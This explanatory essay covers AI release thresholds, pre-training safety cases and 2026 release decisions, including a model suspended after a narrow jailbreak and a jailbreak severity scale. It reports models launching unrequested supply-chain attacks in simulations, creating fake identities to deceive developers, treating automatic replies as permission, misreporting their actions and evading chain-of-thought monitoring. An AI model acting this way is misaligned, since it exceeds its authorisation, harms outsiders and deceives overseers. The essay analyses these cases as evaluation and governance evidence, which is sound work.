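The main argument against numerical thresholds is that the tests aren't precise enough to justify them. A model with an answer rate of 4.8% passes a 5% limit and one with 5.2% fails, though a few different questions or a stricter grader could reverse either result. Numerical rules can also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy specified using 1% of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold. It dropped both in October 2024, partly for this reason and partly because the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise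 buffer. It now tries to match the effort it expects from real adversaries, which is more sensible but harder to check.

Even a carefully defined numerical threshold can need frequent revision. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In its example of the second condition, better algorithms and more computing normally amount to a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 because readers could confuse faster progress with more productive researchers. In July it revised the threshold again, so that steady progress doesn't count even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It admits that the threshold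 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also concedes that relying on judgement has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's argument is adequate. Until then, the consequences of crossing a threshold depend partly on competition. Anthropic doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. For its most capable models, it promises to delay when it has a significant lead, or when every relevant competitor has strong protections that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Even a precise threshold would be of little use if a company could set it aside whenever a rival was close behind.

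In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended common capability thresholds for all companies, based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. It equals exp(−*L*), where *L* is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

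Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would therefore need a common test to offer the main benefit of a fixed number. It also doesn't measure how easily someone can elicit a dangerous behaviour, since two models could predict text equally well and differ completely in what they refuse. OpenAI wants the requirements at the first threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor their models, but it sets no numerical standard for this and expects interpretation to involve "some degree of judgment".

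### Safety cases before training continues

Release thresholds come too late for a model that could cause harm while its developer is still training it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as normally concerning deployment, so OpenAI's proposal would apply them earlier.

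The Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety. Each of them can veto the run.
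4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time. A new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan for pausing every affected run.

The procedure combines judgement with a fixed rule. The leaders can stop a run without relying on a numerical limit, and the automatic pause takes effect even if nobody has decided that an alert is serious enough. The individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to overrule one worried reviewer. But these reviewers all work for OpenAI and face the same commercial pressure, so it is important that the proposal would give outside auditors enough access to check the evidence.

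OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

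## Cases in which such evidence affected a release

Three release decisions in 2026 depended on the kinds of evidence described so far. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 after researchers got past some of its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber abilities, then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in internal tests.

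### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Because the testing ended without a success, it did not establish how much effort a universal jailbreak would take. It also provided little evidence about narrow jailbreaks, which bring out one specific behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some narrow jailbreaks.

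Researchers at Amazon soon found one that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly spoke to US officials, though his concerns were about frontier models in general.

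On 12 June, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But the Trump adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed, according to a Tom's Hardware report listed in the notes to the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026). The Pentagon had also named Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, so it is hard to tell whether another company would have received the same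 order.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of the increase.

The 99% figure is for a method that Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise, so it is weak evidence about new methods. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

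### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers could hardly release any new ones.

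If the other models' results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report added little risk, but they don't show what else the jailbreak could elicit. Suppose Mythos 5 can find 40 of 50 difficult vulnerabilities and the best of the weaker models can find 10. If Fable 5 finds 11 with the jailbreak, Anthropic's safeguards still block access to nearly all of the model's extra ability. If it finds 35, they block access to very little of it, even if the first vulnerabilities that Amazon found were easy. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but the comparisons it describes used only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

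Anthropic also had an interest in the answer. Its strongest outside support comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. However, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. That may be why the public has CAISI's verdict only from Anthropic.

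The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was more sympathetic to the government. It pointed out that Anthropic itself considered the unprotected model too dangerous for the public. It argued that Fable 5 would pose much the same danger if people could easily get past its safeguards, and that governments intervene against comparable risks from other technologies. This argument depends on how easily people can reach the dangerous abilities, and one narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that this is easy. FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 also counts against the argument, though FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the model's replies.

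Anthropic had tested mainly for universal jailbreaks, while the government acted on a narrow one. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. As part of the settlement, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards before future major releases. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that Anthropic had "done what we asked". This suggests that the government considered the company's cooperation as well as the classifier's test results.

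### Anthropic's severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for help that significantly speeds up experts' work or matches its quality, with severe consequences if misused.
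- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

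Evaluators add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same amount. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on the product of how much it helps each attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with and how many people can use it. Because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, adding scores on a logarithmic scale multiplies these factors. If each point tripled the risk, four more points would multiply it by 81. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", but doesn't show that a point for discoverability changes the risk as much as a point for capability gain.

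If points on different criteria are not equivalent, the total can be misleading. Suppose every score runs from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that helps slightly with many attacks might score 1 for capability gain and 4 for everything else, a total of 13. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with the same attacks, but that few people could find, might score 1 for how easy it is to find and 4 for everything else, also 13. A developer deciding which to fix first would probably want to know more than the total, because the first is already in use but does little harm each time, while the second could quickly become far worse if someone posts it online. Reporting the potential harm separately from the ease of obtaining and using the method would show this difference.

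The rule about zero is sound, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools adds no risk, however many people use it. But it means the boundary between 0 and 1 matters a great deal. If evaluators decided that the well-known trick gave no capability gain, it would drop from 13 points to the bottom level. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether there was any capability gain. By Anthropic's account there was none, so the jailbreak would presumably have been rated CJS-0.

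Someone other than the developer should probably make that judgement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies have reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. They support the new scale, but want independent experts to hear appeals and, eventually, an outside organisation to grade jailbreaks for every company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and he says companies also dispute the severity of its findings.

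### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that lets an AI model find the flaw when no other tool can is rated severe on the scale. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because attackers can already find it with any scanner, and the rating falls to CJS-0.

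For a decision about a single jailbreak, the current baseline seems right. Taking a model offline because it can find Log4Shell would protect nobody. The case is less clear when the model is compared with a rival AI model. Anthropic stated that other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without a jailbreak, which makes its comparison fairly strong. If those models had needed jailbreaks too, the comparison would have depended on how much effort each one took, and Fable 5 might still have required the least.

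A current baseline also becomes more permissive as the industry advances. If each new model adds only a little to what is already available, a jailbreak of any one of them gets a low score, even if together they add a lot. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, avoids this. A developer could use the current baseline to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and a fixed one to judge how strong a new model's safeguards must be.

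The rating can also rise again if rival companies fix their safeguards or withdraw their models, because a jailbreak that added nothing last month might then become the easiest remaining way to get the same help. The developer should therefore date the rating, list the tools used for comparison, and repeat the rating when those tools change.

### Restricted cyber access for GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a threshold in place before it tested the model. Its April 2025 framework defines "Critical" cyber capability in words. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

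- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, with no human involved
- plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had done so. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, reports that, among other results, the model found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control.

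Outside tests confirmed that Astra was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite".

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Vetted security professionals were to face fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

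The threshold concerned what Astra could do, but the release depended on how hard those abilities were to elicit. OpenAI required safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra for such attacks, and also wanted protection against the model taking unauthorised action on its own. It stated this standard in words rather than numbers, like those in its framework.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

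The UK AI Security Institute tested the second danger before Astra's release and published its findings on 28 September. In a simulation, it gave models a security test with a limited scope and recorded whether they attacked software outside it. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

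In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The institute then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

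The percentages may be quite uncertain. If each model had the same number of runs, 29.2% and 6.3% could come from as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% range would then be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. The difference between Astra and Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance, but GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate, and still show no attacks in 48 runs.

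The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios the institute chose because they might bring the behaviour out, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. To estimate the rate in real use, a developer would multiply it by the share of tasks that resemble those scenarios and by the share of attacks the safeguards fail to stop. If one task in 100,000 resembled the test and the safeguards stopped 95% of attacks, Astra would complete an attack in about one task in 7 million. If one task in 1,000 resembled the test and the safeguards stopped only half of attacks, the rate would be about one in 7,000.

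The higher estimate may be more accurate for security professionals, because they give the model tasks like those in the test. OpenAI planned to relax the cyber restrictions for vetted professionals. Limiting the dangerous abilities to this group makes deliberate misuse less likely, but their work is also the most likely to lead the model to exceed its authorisation. Monitoring and isolation from live systems therefore matter most for these users.

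OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a recreation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Astra, tested without its usual safeguards, never exceeded its authorisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 63 per 100,000, which is less than 1/400 of the rate in the institute's test. The flags covered different behaviour, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much the choice of task can matter.

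The ranking may have reversed because OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident worked for similar situations but did not carry over to supply-chain attacks. A developer that relied only on the recreated incident would have concluded that the problem was solved. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

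According to the institute, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. This could bias the rate in either direction, because a model might hold back if it suspects a test, or attack more freely if it believes that nobody real can be harmed. However, other models have taken such actions outside simulations. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two.

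### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, for example by misreporting which actions it had taken. It also started tasks without asking for permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (InfoCity, 2026).

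Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain gave no figure for that bar. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk cites the decision not to release the model as an example of holding one back, but gives no figure either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

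Other releases soon followed the decision. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical cyber threshold, and applied the protections it had built for Astra. It reported that GPT-6.1 Terra was better than the previous Terra model at staying within scope and disclosing its limitations. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

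GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra in the areas that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the two models' results as similar on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, and then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

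OpenAI cannot have required a new model to be at least as good as the last released one in every respect, because on these results GPT-6.2 would have failed as well as GPT-6.1. It must have accepted some deterioration in how fully the model reports on its work, or given more weight to other results, which fits Jain's remark that safety decisions involve "a trade-off". It is unclear whether OpenAI released GPT-6.2 because it was enough of an improvement over GPT-6.1 or because OpenAI had become more willing to accept the same weakness.

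The cyber safeguards also became more important. In December, the UK AI Security Institute announced that both released versions of Astra took over a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 and $429 with GPT-6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had disabled the safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford many attempts at these prices. When GPT-6.2 launched, OpenAI planned to reduce cyber refusals only for a smaller group that it approves separately.

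### Who decided, and on what measure

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Main evidence | Threshold published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending Fable 5, June | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic then suspended it for everyone | One narrow jailbreak | None |
| Restoring Fable 5, July | The US government | A new classifier, CAISI's review and Anthropic's commitments | None |
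| Restricting GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, September | OpenAI | Capability tests and expert assessments | Yes, in words |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | None with a figure |

Only the Astra restrictions followed from a threshold published in advance, and it was a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The US government published no comparable procedure for Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear technical grounds.

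The outcomes also look inconsistent. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days because of a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new, while Astra, which completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, was still on sale a month after the institute published that figure. Part of the difference is justified, because Amazon got past safeguards that were switched on, whereas the institute had switched Astra's classifiers off. But no common scale covers both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's severity scale rates jailbreaks and has no score for a model that attacks outsiders without being asked.

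Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours, add a classifier and restore access only because it had kept the model's weights private. OpenAI gave up this option for gpt-oss when it published the weights.
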